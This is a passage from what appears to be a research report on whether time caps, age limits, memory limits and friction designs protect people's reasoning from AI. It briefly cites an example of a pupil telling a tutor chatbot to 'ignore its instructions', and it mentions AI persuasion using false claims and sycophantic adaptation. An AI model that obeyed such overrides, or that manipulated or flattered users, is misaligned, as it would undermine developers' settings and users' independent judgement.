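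China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to products that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. After every two hours of continuous use, the company must remind the user to watch the time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this requirement as covering only users who seem dependent, but City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), applies it to all users.

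A second California law, SB 1119, goes further by requiring companies, from 1 July 2027, to limit users under 18 by default to one hour per session and two hours per day (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Only a parent can change these settings. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's specific duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws signed in 2026, the state may have no rule on breaks for minors until July.

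In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) distinguish "soft" measures, which suggest a break, from "hard" ones, which enforce it. They expect people who are addicted or under pressure to overwork to ignore suggestions, which they compare to the warnings on tobacco and betting products. They also point out that chatbots on free plans already stop answering for several hours once a user reaches a quota, so companies know how to enforce one. Companies set these quotas for financial reasons, though, and a user can often pay to continue.

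A cap leaves people more time to reason for themselves, but it preserves their ability only if they spend some of that time practising. A pupil whose chatbot does her algebra in ten minutes will never reach the limit. A cap or a reminder may do more to protect people's ownership of their beliefs. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, false beliefs often grew as a user returned with one suspicion after another. A forced stop could interrupt this and give the user a chance to talk to someone else. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards became "less reliable" in longer interactions, according to The Straits Times' *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*.

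But in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 14 minutes of conversation with an AI was enough to influence people. A teenager could have eight such conversations every day without breaking California's new limit. Liu and colleagues also measured losses in unaided arithmetic and reading after sessions of about 15 minutes or less. And a time limit does little for the variety of views in a society if everyone still uses the same few assistants.

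### Age limits

Children have the most to lose from handing over their thinking to AI, because they haven't yet learned many of the skills it can replace. An age limit could give them time to learn to reason without AI. It could also help them form their own values. If a whole generation of pupils learned some subjects without AI, researchers would also have a comparison group.

China's rules ban companies from offering minors virtual partners or virtual family members. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services. Companies must also provide a mode for minors with options such as usage limits and regular reminders of reality, but the rules don't set a number of hours.

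California has so far preferred conditions on chatbots to a general ban. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reports that in 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from under-18s unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. The package he signed in September 2026 includes one outright ban, a four-year ban on making and selling toys with companion chatbots.

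These rules mostly concern friendship, romance and safety. China's exclude learning tools that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so a 12-year-old may use one to write every essay. California's definition is broader and probably covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT. That makes some sense, since people can start using a chatbot for one purpose and end up using it for another. Raine first turned to ChatGPT for help with his maths homework, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). But the broader definition also means that time spent learning fractions may count towards the same limit as time spent confiding in a companion chatbot.

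An age limit can only postpone the problem. Someone who reaches 18 with good habits may keep them, or may let a chatbot do their reading in their first year at university. A limit for children also won't help doctors and programmers, who can lose skills in middle age.

### Tasks without AI

Some limits bar AI from particular tasks. A school can hold supervised exams without AI, a hospital can have its doctors read some scans unaided, and a court can keep AI out of the jury room. These limits protect the ability to reason because people must use it, and they protect the habit of reasoning if people do so regularly.

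An exam without AI also gives students a reason to practise solving problems on their own beforehand, but this reason may be too weak if the exam is far off or counts for little. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on an exam without AI, so the prospect of an exam doesn't guarantee good practice. Short weekly tests without AI would probably help more, since students would find out early what they can't do.

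The effect of a limit also depends on where it applies. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California schools began enforcing limits or bans on smartphones during the school day in July 2026. This may keep chatbots off pupils' phones in class, but it doesn't cover the laptops they use for homework. A teacher who wants to know whether her pupils can write an argument could have them draft one in class, then let them use AI to look for weaknesses.

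Reserving decisions for people is less reliable. A judge may sign every sentence herself and still take her reasons from an AI's summary. For the judgement to remain her own, the court would have to keep AI out of some of her deliberation as well as the final decision. For example, she could write down a provisional view based on the evidence before reading the summary. If many people form their first views separately in this way, their views may also remain more varied.

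The laws on companion chatbots don't try to protect people's unaided skills. China's rules exclude work assistants, question-answering services and research tools unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. SB 1119 exempts chatbots that employers provide only for their workers or that colleges provide only for teaching. Much of the evidence of weaker unaided skill comes from these settings. The exemptions are understandable, since a two-hour cap would make no sense for a programmer, but they leave it to employers and teachers to protect skills.

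### Memory and fresh sessions

Companies can also limit how much one conversation affects the next. SB 1119 requires companies to switch off "persistent conversational memory" for children by default, so that a chatbot doesn't use earlier conversations in later ones. For users aged 16 and 17, a company may leave memory on if it has effective controls, including ones that stop the chatbot from returning to risky topics. The law also requires companies to turn off push notifications, which would prompt children to come back.

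Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* that an assistant's memory of its user matters. Unlike a calculator, which never adapts to the person using it, a personalised assistant collects more information about her each time, while she gets less practice at whatever it does for her. They accept that this argument doesn't apply to systems that retain nothing about their users.

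Switching memory off could make it harder for a chatbot to tailor its flattery to a user, and a new session wouldn't start from the conclusions of the last one. This mainly protects people's ownership of their beliefs. But a man who is convinced that his colleagues are plotting against him can still describe the plot again in a new session. Oberman's model of reliance also implies that wiping a chatbot's memory removes the incentive to build reliance only if the user's trust resets too.

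Memory limits do almost nothing to protect people's ability to reason, because a chatbot with no memory can write an essay just as well. They may also make an AI tutor worse, since a tutor that remembers that a pupil confuses area with perimeter can set her the right exercise next week. SB 1119 partly allows for this by not counting information that supports a user's preferences, including educational settings, as persistent memory.

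### Duties and voluntary features

Developers can add break reminders, time limits or a minimum age without a law requiring them, but they can also remove them in the next update. Chalkidis and Søgaard doubt that companies have much reason to offer effective limits, since encouraging people to leave reduces traffic and possibly income. They note that some models can already end a conversation to protect the AI's supposed welfare.

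Legal duties are harder to drop, though some carry small penalties. In China, a company that refuses to correct a violation can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $15,000. The maximum doubles if someone's life or health was harmed. Such a fine would matter little to a large company, but the authorities can also halt the service, which would matter much more. SB 243 lets people who were harmed sue for at least $1,000 per violation. SB 1119 adds independent audits and allows public prosecutors and harmed children to sue.

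AI companies don't always oppose laws that require limits they could otherwise offer voluntarily. OpenAI supports SB 1119 and has said that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. A company may find it easier to limit its young users' time when its competitors must do the same.

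### Does the ability come back?

A limit on AI use restores a skill only if it reduces the kind of use that weakened the skill and the person then recovers. Margondai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of recovery. Within a session, someone who has been passively reading an AI's answers can become attentive again in minutes or hours if she stops and thinks for herself. A skill that has faded over months or years needs sustained practice. A break that restores only her attention might leave her feeling in charge but still unable to do the work.

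The paper is theoretical, but it draws on an old and well-supported finding that people relearn things faster than they learned them the first time. That is encouraging for an accountant who has let her arithmetic slip and has time to revise. It is less useful for a pilot whose automatic controls fail, because he needs the skill immediately. The finding also gives a further reason to protect children more than adults, since faster relearning doesn't help a child who never learned to weigh an argument.

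The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is the most direct evidence of what happens when people stop using AI. Its doctors did as well afterwards as before, but they had shown no clear loss to recover from. The results were less encouraging in the essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues. According to Margondai and colleagues, people who had relied on a language model continued to underperform when they later had to write unaided. But they had only a single session without help, which is weak evidence of what a month of practice would do.

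Margondai and colleagues also cite research on navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found poorer spatial memory in people who had used GPS more over their lives, and saw the same pattern in a three-year follow-up. Other researchers found that part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, is larger in London taxi drivers who navigate for themselves, and larger still in those with more years of practice. These studies suggest that navigation skills depend on use, but they don't show that turning off GPS one day a week restores lost skills.

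Spending more time with a chatbot seems to be associated with some harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a study in which Fang and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But loneliness may lead people to spend more time with chatbots, in which case a time limit would take away company without making them less lonely.

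Chalkidis and Søgaard say that their proposals, including quotas, still need testing. Computer scientists have paid the topic little attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025, and found ten about threats to thinking or mental health and none about deskilling. Such a search misses papers that use other words, and psychologists and doctors publish elsewhere, but the result suggests that the people who build these systems have had other priorities.

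Some researchers suggest learning from video games and social media instead. China also limits how long minors may play online games, and research on gaming could show whether children obey a cap, how they get around it, and what else they do with the time. We could learn much less from it about reasoning. Hours of play are a reasonable measure of the problem a gaming cap is meant to solve, but a child might spend less time using AI and still have it do all her homework, because getting an answer takes seconds.

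A useful trial would randomly split regular AI users into three groups. For two months, one group would do certain tasks without AI, another would have its hours of AI use capped, and the third would use AI as usual. Researchers would test everyone without AI before the trial, immediately after it and several months later. If only the first group improved, practice without AI would matter more than total hours of use.

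### Two people with the same hour

Suppose Nadia and Tom both write four reports a day for an insurance company, and each uses an AI assistant for an hour a day. Nadia pastes in her notes and asks for a finished report, then spends about 15 minutes on each, mostly asking for changes in tone. Tom writes each report himself first, then spends 15 minutes asking the assistant which claims are weak and deciding whether the assistant is right.

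Tom and Nadia spend the same amount of time using AI, but Tom practises reasoning four times a day and Nadia hardly at all. If the company cuts the limit to 30 minutes, Nadia can still get four finished reports by no longer asking for changes, while Tom can get criticism on only two of his. The cap halves the help that made Tom think without reducing Nadia's reliance on AI. She may even check the reports less than before.

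A two-minute cap would force Nadia to write, but it would leave Tom with almost no criticism. A better limit would require everyone to write a first draft before using AI, then let them use it. The company could enforce this by having people write one report a week offline.

The evidence favours Tom's method, though not decisively. In the second fraction trial, people who had asked for hints did better alone than people who had asked for answers, but both groups had chosen how to use the AI. Baldeo's study of working adults has the same weakness. Business News This Week reports that the 58 percent who agreed that AI "did most of the thinking" in their simulated work tasks had less confidence in their own reasoning.

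Tom could lose something too. If the assistant always raises the same objections, he may learn to look only for those, and so may everyone else in the office who asks it for criticism. Tom could show some drafts to a colleague instead.

### Is it wrong to limit adults?

A government that caps adults' use of AI overrides their judgement about their own minds, which would be an odd way to protect their independence. Adults can decide whom to marry and how to vote, so they can presumably decide whether to have AI write their letters. They also know things that an official doesn't, such as whether two hours with a chatbot were wasted or gave them their first clear explanation of their mortgage.

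One reply is that many limits restrict the company more than the user. When Newsom signed the new laws, he said that parents "can't compete with the engineering", and adults may sometimes be in the same position. China's rules require companies to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave and forbid them to prolong the conversation to keep her there. These requirements don't override the user's wishes, since she has already decided to go. A break reminder is only slightly more intrusive. The objection is therefore strongest against hard caps on use.

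Another reply is that limits on AI use protect other people. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, someone who stops learning also leaves her community knowing less. A limit that protects this shared knowledge isn't paternalistic, because it isn't for her own good. But this argument is broad enough to justify making adults attend evening classes too, and nobody has measured the effect of one person's chatbot use on shared knowledge well enough to support a compulsory cap.

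Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, finds a wider disagreement behind the American and Chinese approaches to artificial intimacy. The American laws that Xin examined mostly let users decide what relationship to have with an AI, and step in for extreme dangers such as suicide. China's draft rules treated users as vulnerable and also aimed to protect their social relationships. SB 1119 narrows the contrast for children, but California's approach to adults still fits Xin's description fairly well.

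Limits that people choose for themselves largely avoid the objection. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance, and wishes she didn't, is like Frankfurt's reluctant smoker. If she sets a limit that she can't undo for a week, she is acting on the desire she endorses. A law could require companies to offer such a setting without requiring anyone to use it.

Baldeo recommends trying a problem before asking an AI, and working without AI at least two or three days a week. The first suggestion fits what other experiments have found about practice. She has not tested the second in a trial, and people who save their difficult work for the days they use AI won't gain much from it. The people who most need voluntary limits may also be the least likely to set them, particularly if they no longer notice how much they rely on AI.

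The case for compulsory limits is stronger for children. We already require them to go to school because they can't yet judge what they will need to know. SB 1119 lets parents relax its default settings to suit their child. But the settings stay fixed if no parent has a linked account, so a responsible 17-year-old whose parents take no interest gets less freedom than a careless one whose parents relax them. Gradually giving older teenagers control over their own limits would seem fairer and would give them practice in using that control.

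### Costs and ways round

Limits can take away benefits. Some trials have found lasting gains from AI that explains or guides, and a cap removes that help along with other uses. Lecher reports a similar objection to California's social media law from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which said the law would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". Industry groups would rather see existing laws enforced to strengthen parental controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). These critics were objecting to rules on feeds and autoplay, but a teenager may also use a chatbot to find information that she can't ask for at home.

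Limits would also hurt some pupils more than others. A pupil with a graduate parent or a paid tutor can ask them for help when her AI time runs out, but another pupil may have nobody at home who can explain a quadratic equation. A school could reduce this problem by restricting finished answers but not explanations, or by offering human help during the hours when it bans AI.

Some limits are much easier to evade than others. SB 1119's two-hour limit applies separately to each operator's chatbots, so a teenager with accounts at three companies could talk for six hours a day. She could also claim to be an adult. Stricter age checks would make this harder but would require adults to reveal more about themselves. Under SB 1119, a company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, and can lift the time limits only for those it knows to be adults.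 A limit that can be evaded may still help a child who drifts into long sessions without much wanting to, but it will do little for one who is determined to continue. Limits on AI use in a supervised exam are much harder to evade, but they apply only during the exam.

People who limit their own use of AI may also lose out to those who don't. A student who writes her own coursework may get a worse mark than a classmate who has AI write his, and an analyst who drafts without AI may finish fewer reports. A rule that applies to everyone in a class or office removes this disadvantage. Chalkidis and Søgaard add that an enforced quota could help people under economic pressure to overwork, since nobody can expect an employee to keep using a system that has shut down for the night. A firm with rivals abroad can't rely on such a rule, because it may not apply to them. The firm would do better to set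 aside a few hours a week for staff to practise the skills it most needs without AI than to cut everyone's use by half.

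## Can AI be designed to keep people thinking?

An AI can be designed so that people do more of the thinking while they use it. In some trials, such designs have also helped people reject the AI's mistakes, though less reliably than supporters hoped. Design can change what happens in each exchange, whereas a limit on hours applies equally to copying the AI's answers and arguing with them. These designs require more time and patience from users, and few researchers have checked whether the benefit lasts beyond the session.

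Most AI designs meant to keep people thinking use friction, a step that makes the user think before accepting an answer. Medicine and aviation already had such steps, including checklists and pauses in which a doctor must consider another diagnosis. Researchers call them cognitive forcing functions.

### One request, two answers

Suppose Maya, a school governor, has to recommend whether her school should drop German to pay for a counsellor. She gives an AI assistant the budget and asks what to say. The assistant recommends the counsellor, lists four reasons and adds a paragraph she can send. She finds it sensible and sends it, three minutes after she started.

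A different assistant first asks which option she favours and why. She writes that German helps pupils get into university. The assistant points out that the budget doesn't show how many pupils take German, so she checks and finds that only eleven do. It then gives her the strongest argument for each option and says it doesn't know how long pupils in the town already wait for counselling. Finally, it asks what matters most to her in a school. She decides on the counsellor and writes the paragraph herself, which takes 25 minutes.

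Maya makes the same recommendation both times. But after the longer exchange she can defend it at a meeting, and she knows that a short waiting list would change her mind. The design doesn't guarantee this, since she could have typed "not sure" at the start and agreed with everything that followed.

### Deciding first, or waiting

To prevent anchoring, some designs have users decide before they see the AI's answer. If the AI's answer differs from theirs, they also have a reason to wonder why. Other designs delay the answer, which gives users time to form a guess. Others hide it behind a button so that users can try the problem alone first.

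In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested all three approaches on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them, and others had no AI.

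When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people chose it 64 percent of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48 percent of the time if they faced friction. Friction undid only part of the damage from bad advice. It raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent, but people without any AI found it 49 percent of the time.

Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with friction, 56 percent without it and 42 percent with no AI. Friction therefore kept the overall benefit of the AI but didn't add to it. Since friction helped people when the AI was wrong, it probably also led them to reject some good suggestions. That may be acceptable when a mistake does much more harm than a missed improvement, as in medicine.

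Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse, and warns of "alert fatigue" among doctors, who may confirm warnings without reading them when there are too many.

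It also matters what the extra step makes people think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. They had planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step, another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. A fourth group was given neither task.

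People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and people who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who faced no friction. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that asking questions works at all than that some questions work better than others. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a company that chose its design by asking users what they liked might well have picked the wrong one.

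### Hints, questions and answers that are hard to copy

A tutoring chatbot withholds the solution and helps the student find it. In the high-school trial by Bastani and colleagues, exam scores dropped among students who had practiced with an ordinary chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints showed no sign of this drop, but no gain either. This is probably the best evidence for any of these designs, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random and then tested everyone without AI.

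The fraction trials by Liu and colleagues support the same conclusion. People who had used the AI for answers later scored 11 percentage points lower without it than they had on the pretest, while those who had used it for hints scored 5 points higher. Comparing each person with their own pretest accounts for some differences in ability, but the hint-seekers chose to ask for hints and may have been more motivated.

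People can also come to depend on hints. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes a study in which Darvishi and colleagues (2024) gave students AI prompts for improving their comments on one another's work. The students wrote specific, useful comments while they had the prompts, but shorter and more generic ones once the prompts were removed. They had apparently relied on the prompts to remind them what a good comment needs and had not learned to remember it themselves. An AI tutor that gradually gives fewer hints might prevent this.

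Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six versions of a chatbot to compare kinds of friction in short writing tasks:

| What the user has to do, or gets | What it is meant to achieve |
|---|---|
| Write a request of at least 20 words, and get a reply about half as long | The user does most of the writing |
| Draft a tentative answer before the chatbot replies | The user plans and has ideas first |
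| Hold down four keys at the corners of the keyboard to see the reply | The user reads closely and can't copy |
| Slide a timer to see the reply for 15 seconds | The user takes in the gist and writes from memory |
| Get one sentence at a time | The user works out the rest |
| Get only questions | The user re-examines her assumptions |

Twenty-four people tried the designs and an ordinary chatbot. All six designs made the work slower and more demanding, and made people feel more strongly that the text was theirs. Their effects on how well people remembered the material were less consistent. The feeling of ownership is only weak evidence of independent thinking, because people may value a text more just because they worked hard on it. The writers who used slanted assistants in the experiments by Bhat and colleagues also felt in control.

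Chen and Gero distinguish friction that directs effort to the task from friction that only makes the product annoying. They tried making the text shake, alternating capital and small letters, and replacing nouns with symbols, but dropped these because the replies became too hard to use. Long waits seemed punitive in a conversation of short exchanges. Even the designs they kept could help or hinder people, depending on what they were trying to do. Asking the user for a first draft suits someone who has an opinion and hasn't yet put it into words, but it irritates someone who only wants to know how to address a letter to a bishop.

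### An AI that argues back

An assistant can also give users the case against what they believe, or against its own answer. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes using several AI systems as "devil's advocates". Systems that combine several AIs usually settle their disagreements and give the user one conclusion. Xu and colleagues would instead show users the disagreement and let them judge it. They warn that the AIs must really differ, because copies of similar models may only appear to debate.

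They cite evidence that a chatbot acting as a critic improved people's critical thinking. But they have not tested their own proposal, so their account of how disagreement would activate analytical parts of the brain is a hypothesis. They also recognise that a person who looks back and forth between two arguments may be thinking hard or just confused, and they suggest combining eye tracking with brain and pupil measurements to tell these apart.

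A more basic problem is that an AI that argues back may win the argument. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems changed people's minds by making many claims, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. An equally skilled devil's advocate could talk Maya out of a sound opinion that she can't defend quickly enough. It would be safer to limit the AI to one or two objections, with sources she can check, and let her answer before it continues.

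Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking people questions that contain no argument, such as what evidence would change their mind, but only when a lot is at stake. They also suggest that an AI agent about to take a serious step should sometimes offer several options instead of asking for a yes or no. People can approve a single plan out of habit, but to choose between several they must at least compare them.

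These methods might also help people resist an AI that tries to manipulate them, but according to *AI Watchdog*, there is no known test of cognitive forcing against manipulation in multi-turn conversations. Most of the evidence comes from single decisions with right or wrong answers. We know much less about whether friction protects people's opinions and values.

### "Autonomy by Design"

Buijsman and colleagues offer a broader plan for AI that supports decisions. They focus on autonomy within a particular area, such as diagnosing patients or lending money, because a person can lose it in one area and keep it in another. They want to protect both skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements in the area, and authentic value-formation, which is the ability to develop values and preferences there that are really one's own.

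Buijsman and colleagues don't object to every loss of skill. A programmer who writes less code himself may achieve more with an AI, and that can be a good exchange. They worry more about people losing the ability to judge decisions and losing control over their own values. People can often regain a lost skill once the AI is gone, but someone whose values have shifted may not notice, or may no longer want the old ones back. Buijsman and colleagues think a change in values is authentic only if the person can at least become aware of it.

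Using a tool competently includes knowing when to doubt it. A cracked shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient has moved and blurred a scan. An AI often gives no comparable sign, so its user doesn't know when to check its output. Buijsman and colleagues recommend building in "defeaters", or information that gives the user a reason to doubt the output. A system could warn a doctor that her patient is unlike those in its training data, or show her evidence it ignored. They describe NarxCare, which estimates whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. It can count painkillers that the patient bought for a sick dog, so a note about the vet's prescription would give the doctor a reason to disregard the score.

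A specific warning like this seems more useful than a general statement of confidence. In the meal experiment, telling people how confident the AI was did not work significantly better than giving an explanation alone, and AI systems can be very confident when they are wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez conclude in *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (2025) that a system's role remains crucial even when it shows its uncertainty.

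Their advice about roles may be the most valuable part of the plan. When a person corrects work the AI has done, her attention drifts and she gets little practice. In one study they cite, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23 percent when a language model wrote the first draft. They would rather have people and AI work independently or do different parts of a job. In a Swedish breast-screening study by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), one radiologist and one AI examined the same images separately, instead of the usual two radiologists, and either could flag a possible cancer. Screening became more sensitive and much more efficient, and the radiologist kept reading images as before.

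This works because reading an image is a separate task with a clear result. The work is harder to divide when someone asks a chatbot how to handle a quarrel with her brother. For work that people and AI have to share, such as writing code, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand.

To protect people's values, they propose adding friction that makes users reflect on what they want, and building systems that adapt to each user's values instead of pulling users towards the AI's own. They are especially concerned about people outside the Western cultures whose values many AI systems favour. For example, an assistant could ask a woman planning her father's care how much weight she gives to family duty, then help her plan on that basis.

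The paper only briefly discusses a risk of adaptation. An assistant that learns a user's values and fits its answers to them could easily become sycophantic, and her values would then be challenged less than before. It would also need a record of what she cares about, which would be useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate her. It would probably be better for the assistant to ask about her values when they matter, show her how they affected its answer, and let her change them.

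Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is still missing for the warnings, the AI-specific training and the friction. They also point out that good design can fail because of the conditions in which people use it. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises can be labelled overprescribers and risk their licences, so a well-designed warning on the screen won't give them much freedom to disagree.

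### What developers tell their models

Developers can also train general chatbots to answer in ways that better support users' thinking, without adding buttons or timers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but the answer should be different if she has said she wants to improve.

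This is close to Frankfurt's idea that people act freely when they endorse the desire they act on. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because the model usually has too little information about the user. Someone who types "just give me the answer" may be a student who endorses that request, a student who will regret it by the exam, or a parent checking homework.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for its models, puts more weight on not steering people. Under these rules, a model should not flatter users or pursue an agenda of its own by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or leaving out viewpoints. In one example, a developer has set up an algebra tutor to give hints, and a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should keep guiding the pupil instead. The developer can therefore decide to withhold answers, and the pupil can't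 overrule that decision.

Rules like these describe what companies want, but models may not follow them. Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to measure how much chatbots support people's control over their own lives. It tests whether a model asks clarifying questions, corrects misinformation, encourages learning, leaves important decisions to the user, keeps social boundaries and avoids trying to change the user's values. AI models write the simulated requests and grade the replies.

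Sturgeon and colleagues found that the models gave users low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models supported users most, but scored worst on not trying to change users' values. More capable models were not consistently more supportive. The companies have since replaced the models tested, so the scores are weak evidence about today's chatbots. They still show that a good overall score can hide a serious weakness.

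The tests also show that encouraging users to reflect can conflict with leaving their values alone. If a chatbot tells a user why her priorities may be mistaken, a grader could reasonably mark the reply up for helping her reflect or down for trying to change her values. The benchmark also measures what chatbots write, not how they affect people. A model might encourage learning in every reply while its users skip to the answer. To measure the effect on users, researchers would have to give people different versions of a chatbot for several months and then test them without it.

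### Time, satisfaction and who gains least

With a thirty-second wait per question, someone who asks an AI twenty questions a day would spend ten minutes waiting. In the meal experiment, people rated the systems with friction as more complex than those without it (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). People who liked and trusted their system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. Companies that choose designs by user satisfaction may therefore reject the ones that keep people thinking.

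Friction may also drive people away, though few experiments are set up to show this. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in turn, but 60 finished in the group without friction and only 45 in the group that looked for assumptions. If the least patient people left, those who remained would look more careful than the full group would have. But 59 people finished in the group that had to answer both kinds of question, so friction alone doesn't explain who left.

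AI tools designed to keep people thinking may do little for users who are short of time. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that lets users trace an AI's claims about research back to the evidence. In its study, the tasks were meant to take about twenty minutes, and more than half of the participants said they didn't have time to use the tool properly. One reported relying on the AI more because of the time limit. Chen and Gero cite a study by Zhi and colleagues in which starting a task alone before getting AI help could improve critical thinking, but only if people had enough time. Employers who adopt such tools will probably see little benefit if they also greatly increase workloads.

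People who don't enjoy hard thinking, which psychologists call having a low "need for cognition", may also gain less. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people with a high need for cognition got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11 percent of the time with friction and 2 percent without it. For people with a low need for cognition, the figures were 6 and 3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easier task of finding the ingredient, though, both groups improved by about the same amount. In the psychiatric experiment, the designs were particularly ineffective for people with a low need for cognition.

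This result is awkward because friction is supposed to help the people most likely to accept an answer without thinking. Beginners may have a similar difficulty. A pupil who has no idea how to start a proof can't write a first attempt, and asking her for one may only convince her that she is bad at mathematics. She needs to see a worked example before she is asked to attempt a proof herself.

Some designs try to avoid these drawbacks. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) describes one that presents the AI as having its own values, without interrupting the writer. This may remind people that a suggestion comes from a particular point of view. The paper also cites research in which people relied more on an AI when it was presented as an expert or a companion, so companies already influence reliance by how they introduce their products.

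### Switching friction off

Users can get around most friction. When Chen and Gero found that people could pad their requests to meet a minimum length, they made the software reject repeated text. Users will find other tricks, and someone whose chatbot keeps asking questions can open a different one. A school can prevent this during a lesson and a hospital can prevent it in its own software, but a company that sells chatbots to the public mostly can't.

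Optional friction can still help. Many people switch on a tutoring mode because they want to learn, and they may only need some help sticking to it when they are tired. A default also affects people who never open the settings. But the people who would benefit most from friction may be the first to turn it off, so an optional mode will do more for motivated users than for everyone else.

Companies also have reasons to leave it off. Users give higher ratings to some conversations that pose more risk to their judgement, and Mitchell and colleagues note that developers often judge AI agents by how many tasks they complete and how rarely users disapprove. An agent that stops to ask what someone is assuming scores worse on both measures than one that carries on, so training on those measures would tend to stop agents from asking.

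A chatbot that asks five questions before it helps also gets five more messages from the user, and a company that earns money from attention may present this as reflection. Longer conversations are therefore no evidence that a design makes people think. Companies should have to show that users catch more errors or do better on their own, preferably in tests run by outsiders. Schools and employers have more reason than individual users to ask for such tests, since they later have to deal with pupils and staff who can't manage without AI.

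### Who decides when people should think?

A designer who decides when people should stop and think is also steering them. Suppose an assistant asks "have you considered the drawbacks?" when a user wants to leave her church, but not when she wants to join one. Even if its questions are fair and its facts are accurate, the pattern favours church membership. The slanted writing assistants influenced people in a similar way.

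Designers can reply, correctly, that no design is neutral. A finished answer also steers people, because it affects which reasons they see and makes it easy to stop there. But the fact that designers must choose something doesn't mean that any particular choice respects the user.

Some design choices clearly respect the user more than others. A designer can base the decision to slow the user down on whether the user's choice can be undone and how often the AI gets similar questions wrong, rather than on which side the user takes. The designer can also tell users why a question has appeared and let them skip it. Outsiders can test for bias by sending the assistant matched requests, such as one about joining a church and one about leaving it, and comparing how many questions it asks in response to each. Christman's test for beliefs also works reasonably well here, because most people would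 accept a pause before an irreversible decision if they knew how it worked, but would resent one that appeared only when they disagreed with the company.

If an AI assistant asks people to think before it gives an answer, adults should be able to skip that step more easily than pupils. A pupil can usually understand why a teacher withholds an answer, and the restriction ends with the course. An adult who asks for a train time, a translation or even a finished letter has often sensibly decided to save her thinking for something else. An assistant that makes her justify that decision every time no longer supports her judgement about what deserves her attention.

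## Can law protect freedom of thought from AI influence?

A law can require companies to keep designs that encourage people to think for themselves, even when the companies would otherwise drop them. Existing laws, however, mainly protect people from manipulation that leads to serious harm. They do little for someone who slowly stops thinking for themselves because an honest AI assistant is usually right. Human-rights treaties protect freedom of thought more strongly than almost any other freedom, but courts have rarely had to decide what violates it. Legislators who want stronger protections must write them without deciding which opinions people should hold.

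### A right that courts rarely apply

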